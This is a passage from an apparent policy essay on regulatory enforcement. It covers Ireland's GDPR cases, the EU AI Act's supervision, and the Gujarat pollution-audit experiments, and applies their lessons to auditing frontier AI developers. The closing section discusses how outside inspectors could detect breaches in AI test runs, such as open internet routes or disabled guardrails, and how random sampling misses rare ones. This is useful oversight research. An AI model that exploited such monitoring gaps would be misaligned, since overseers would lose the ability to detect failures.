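The DPC says the fines are unpaid because the law forbids it to collect them during an appeal, and most of the large ones are under appeal. It also fights these appeals. Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one while a separate case went through the EU's courts, but the DPC got the Court of Appeal to reverse that decision in May 2025.

Companies and judges cause some of the delay. In December 2025, when the GDPR was more than seven years old, the High Court held a three-day hearing on preliminary questions in LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine. The questions included what kind of appeal the law allows and whether a company may bring new evidence. In another case, a person asked Meta for a copy of their data in 2018. The DPC produced a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta went to court to challenge the draft. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed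 about AI policy rarely mentioned this kind of obstruction, but it may become more common once a regulator starts issuing decisions.

The DPC also defends its preference for talking to companies early, saying that this prevents breaches before anyone's data is at risk and leads to "better outcomes for individuals". In 2025 it recorded 498 supervisory contacts in the multinational technology sector. Talking to companies early is a form of cooperative enforcement, and some evidence about its results comes from AI cases.

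The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). It made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches it reviewed in 2024 and 2025, and 95% went ahead without the DPC delaying them. The second figure could reflect efficient advice or a regulator that seldom gets in the way, and knowing how many recommendations the companies followed would help show which. At least one intervention had a visible effect. In 2024 the DPC found problems with how Meta told people that it would train an AI model on their data, and with the form for objecting, and Meta paused the training without having been fined.

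### Did companies change what they do with data?

Google says it has substantially changed its handling of location data since 2019. If so, the changes began years before the fine and before the DPC opened its formal inquiry. The complaints, the new law or bad publicity may have prompted them. BEUC and several member groups filed another complaint in 2022, arguing that Google's designs still misled people. The DPC's inquiry covered conduct only up to February 2020, so its decision does not settle who was right about the later changes.

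After the Board's ruling, Meta stopped relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for advertising. It tried another justification, and then asked for consent, offering a paid version without advertisements to people who refused. This gave users a new choice, but Meta kept targeting advertisements at those who did not pay. The binding ruling on the law and later rulings by courts and regulators probably did more to bring about these changes than a €210 million fine, which was under appeal.

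Orders to change a practice can also stall in court. In April 2025 the DPC told TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China if it could not make them lawful within six months. TikTok argued that complying would cost billions of dollars and force it to move thousands of staff. In November the High Court put the order on hold, on condition that TikTok tell users more about the transfers. The court later asked the DPC to reassess the order, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*.

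The TikTok case also showed that the DPC may not detect a company's false answers. For most of the inquiry, TikTok said that staff in China could view European data remotely but that no such data was stored there. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some had been stored on Chinese servers, which it said it had discovered only in February. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July, so a single false answer may add years to the process.

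Small Irish bodies provide the clearest examples of changed practice. After ordering Sligo County Council to fix its camera surveillance, the DPC visited the sites, found new signs and better security, and confirmed within a year of its decision that the council had complied. The council was also fined €29,500, but its practice seems to have changed because the order took effect and the DPC inspected the sites.

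### Deadlines for future cases

The EU has accepted that the cross-border system is too slow. On 26 November 2025 it adopted a regulation with common rules for handling these cases (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). Under the deal lawmakers reached that June, a lead regulator would have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases and a 12-month limit for simple ones (Mondaq, *Enhancing GDPR enforcement*). By comparison, the investigation into Google ran for 42 months before other authorities saw a preliminary draft.

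The new rules should help with the part of the delay that regulators control, but they apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so they will not help with the DPC's existing backlog. They also do not cover purely domestic cases like the Tullamore one or speed up the Irish courts, where most of the money is held up. A deadline also does not guarantee a decision on time, as the FSA showed with RBS's capital.

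### What the AI Act avoids, and what it gives up

The AI Act avoids the one-stop shop for general-purpose models by making the European Commission their only supervisor. A developer can't choose its regulator by choosing where to put its European office, and the strictness of enforcement doesn't depend on how much one country relies on that developer's taxes. The Commission doesn't have to send a draft fine to national authorities that may object. The EU's courts review its fines directly, without a national judge having to confirm them first.

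But the one-stop shop lets other regulators overrule a lenient one. When Ireland proposed not to fine Meta, they insisted on a fine and won. The AI Act has no such safeguard. If the Commission is lenient with OpenAI, no other regulator can overrule it, and the Act's scientific panel can warn of a dangerous model but cannot impose a fine. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so a threat of tariffs puts pressure on the same institution that decides whether to punish an American developer. Under the GDPR, a government seeking leniency across Europe would have to persuade many independent authorities.

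Ireland also keeps some influence over frontier AI because training data often includes personal information. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to develop its Grok models. It was still gathering information at the end of the year. By February 2026 it had opened another inquiry involving Grok and had five large investigations into X under way, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

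## Factory inspections in Gujarat: experiments on inspection and auditing

After RBS failed, Britain's bank regulator changed its staffing, methods and attitude within about three years, so nobody can say which change mattered most. A field experiment avoids this problem. Researchers choose some companies at random, change how the regulator treats them, and compare them with the rest. Because chance decides which group a company joins, a clear later difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Such experiments are rare. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a survey of research on workplace safety rules, found 28 original studies of their effects, and most did not assign anything at random.

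Two of the most useful experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, the economist who described the "three-I problem", ran them with three colleagues and the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. One experiment gave factories more inspections, which had little effect. The other changed who chose and paid the factories' auditors, and reduced pollution.

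The Board supervises about 20,000 plants and uses its powers fairly often. In the year before the audit experiment, it issued violation citations to about a quarter of the plants that later took part, and had the electricity or water cut off at about one in ten. That record shows little sign of a preference for light regulation, yet many plants still broke the pollution limits.

### Twice as many inspections

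The Board had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, describes how the experiment provided the missing inspections. The researchers assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 to the Board's usual practice. The Board's own engineers and scientists visited each plant in the first group in the first quarter of the year. Each of these plants then had a 66% chance of another visit in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. This group received more than twice as many inspections as the other.

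*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra visits increased compliance only slightly. If a lack of staff were the main problem, the visits should have reduced pollution noticeably.

The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. These might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits officials had chosen.

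The Board's penalties depended on how far a plant exceeded the pollution limit. Records from the audit experiment show that plants polluting at up to one and a half times the limit received a closure warning or a disconnection order in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. An extra inspection therefore posed little risk to a moderately dirty factory.

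The experiment added visits and also took away the officials' choice of where to make them. To separate the effects of these changes, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of a regulator that has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment's results. In their simulations, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

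That threefold difference depends on the model being right, but the disappointing result of the extra visits was measured without it. The difference also applies to the inspections the Board already makes, and one more visit to a plant that gets ten a year would probably achieve less than the first few did.

The experiment shows that an agency can waste extra staff, not that extra staff are useless. If the AI Office hired the 38 people it has asked for and had them review every developer on a fixed rota, it might see similarly little change. Because the rota would look fair and be easy to defend, the office could stick with it, and enforcement could stay weak despite the bigger budget.

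The results also fit poorly with a simple version of the ignorance explanation. Gujarat's officials knew enough to choose which factories to inspect much better than chance. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information on pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. These findings are compatible, since an official may know which factories have a bad reputation without knowing what they are emitting this month.

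### Auditors whom nobody believed

In principle, the Board also got information from auditors. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

As safeguards, the court had required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and allowed the Board to disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But auditors still had to please the plants they audited to get more work.

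*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which was suspiciously low because a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

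By then the Board barely checked the audit reports because it didn't trust them. Industry went to court to abolish the scheme because the Board wasn't following up on the reports, and lost. In each year of the experiment, about three in ten plants submitted no audit, although the law allowed the Board to close them for it. Some of these plants said the requirement did not apply to them.

The Board didn't know how much many of the plants polluted, but it knew that the audit reports it received were bad, and it had the power to disqualify the auditors who wrote them. Thirteen years passed between the court's order and the experiment. The delay looks a lot like inertia, although auditors and factories also benefited from the arrangement and may have resisted change.

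### What happened when the factories stopped choosing

The audit experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid the fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

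The clearest evidence of false reporting is for fine particles from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, but repeat checks found that 59% were. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they attracted little attention.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the particle limit | Repeat checks in the same range |
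|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. They already knew how to measure pollution, so training them or replacing them with better engineers would not have addressed the problem.

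The factories then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, and here they spread very widely. For one common measure of water pollution, the difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

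Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Factories seem to have responded to the penalties they expected. A plant polluting at twelve times the limit had good reason to reduce its pollution to four times the limit, where the Board was much less likely to cut off its power, but little reason to go further.

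The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment also cannot show which part of the package caused the effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. Two years may also be too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

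In January 2015, the Board issued new audit guidelines based on the experiment, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, from the International Growth Centre, which helped to fund the experiment. The guidelines included random assignment, fixed or central payment, and random checks. They came three and a half years after the final pollution survey, even though the Board had helped to design the experiment.

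### Penalties and what they add

People who say that a regulator needs "more resources" can easily confuse more visits, better information and credible penalties. The inspection experiment mainly added visits, the audit experiment mainly improved information, and neither changed the penalties. The Board already had a reputation for cutting off electricity, and Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if a truthful report would cost them more than cleaning up. If the Board had never punished anyone, the audit reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

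Research on workplace safety provides more evidence on penalties, although most of it is not experimental. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) is the newest review and covers 37 publications from Europe and North America. Its pooled estimate is that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injuries than uninspected ones, with a plausible range from 3% to 43%. Their estimated risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but the range for that estimate just includes no effect.

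Such comparisons can mislead in either direction. Inspectors often go where the danger is greatest, which makes inspections look less useful than they are. They also go where there has just been an accident, which makes inspections look more useful than they are, because a workplace that has had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next even without an inspection.

An older review, Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, is more cautious for similar reasons. It found 23 studies up to January 2013 and rated the evidence low to very low quality. Inspections seemed to reduce injuries after more than three years but probably not sooner, and the two randomised trials found no difference after one year. Longer or more frequent inspections probably did not improve compliance, much as in Gujarat. Cochrane also mentions workers' suspicion that employers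 fix things temporarily for the inspector. An AI company could do this just as easily before a scheduled visit.

Reviewers disagree about the effect of fines, which Cochrane considers uncertain. But *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, which included 43 studies from roughly the same period, found strong evidence for several ways of enforcing safety rules. Sandy Smith reports in the trade publication EHS Today that its main conclusion was that there is strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without them do not.

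The two teams probably disagree because they set different standards of proof. The larger review graded the best studies available, while Cochrane marks down any study that cannot rule out other causes. It seems reasonable to believe that penalties help, but with less confidence than "strong evidence" suggests. There is even less evidence on the heaviest sanctions, because Cochrane found no usable studies of prosecution or closure. Ayres and Braithwaite put these sanctions at the top of their pyramid, and their theory depends on them.

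One American result is more favourable to random inspections than the result from Gujarat. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* finds that workplace inspections the federal safety agency assigned at random reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the following five years. The benefit may have taken time to build up, as Cochrane's review would suggest, and the Gujarat plants had less time. The paper also estimates that inspectors could have prevented 66% more injuries, at no extra cost, by visiting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. American officials apparently had more room to improve their targeting than Gujarat's did.

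### From chimneys to models

AI developers will soon have auditors too, under Illinois's law and the White House accord. The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, where the arrangement failed. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister's complaint about a similar system for new building projects: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." They think the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. They also think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that the record of American credit rating agencies suggests reputation is not enough.

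Copying Gujarat's solution for AI would be hard, mainly because of the repeat checks. These worked because two technicians who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get nearly the same number, and the law sets a limit on that number. Two good teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can honestly get different results, depending on which tools they give the model and how long they let it run, and no law sets a limit on those results. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, the auditors might learn to run the tests that everyone else runs and miss anything new.

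But the summer's failures often involved simpler questions than that, such as whether a test environment had an open route to the internet or whether the company's usual guardrails were running. A second auditor could check either point in the same way as the first. A regulator could start with facts like these and leave the harder judgement about how dangerous a model is to people willing to debate it.

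The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms shared more than two hundred plants, so no auditor depended on one client. The main duties of California's law fall on only about five companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for an AI auditing profession, recommends limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client, and notes that auditors could stay below the limit more easily by also working for other kinds of company. It adds that there are few experts and that many of them own shares in frontier developers. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if most of those on the list have a stake in one of the companies.

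Central payment would transfer more easily, since a regulator could collect a levy just as well from five companies as from five hundred. But auditors' assignments would have to last longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier developer's computer systems are much more complicated than a dye factory.

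With so few developers, a regulator can also visit all of them, but it has to decide where to look inside each one. Random checks are as poor at finding rare, extreme cases here as they were in Gujarat. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. If each breach was a single run, an inspector who read a random 1% of the runs, or 1,400, would have had about a 3% chance of seeing at least one breach, and would have needed to read about 29,000 for an even chance.

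An inspector who began with security alerts would do much better. OpenAI's alert of 27 June led directly to the right evaluation. But the alerts belong to the developer, so a regulator can use them to target inspections only if it has access. Ten experts with access to the alerts would probably find more problems than fifty who had to choose runs at random.

Nobody can repeat the Gujarat experiments with only five AI companies, because one unusual company could determine the result. A regulator could still randomly choose which of a company's test runs outsiders monitor, then compare how many problems were found with and without monitoring. The FAA did something similar when it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. An experiment within one company would be modest, but it would provide better evidence than anyone now has about whether outside monitoring of AI tests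 works.
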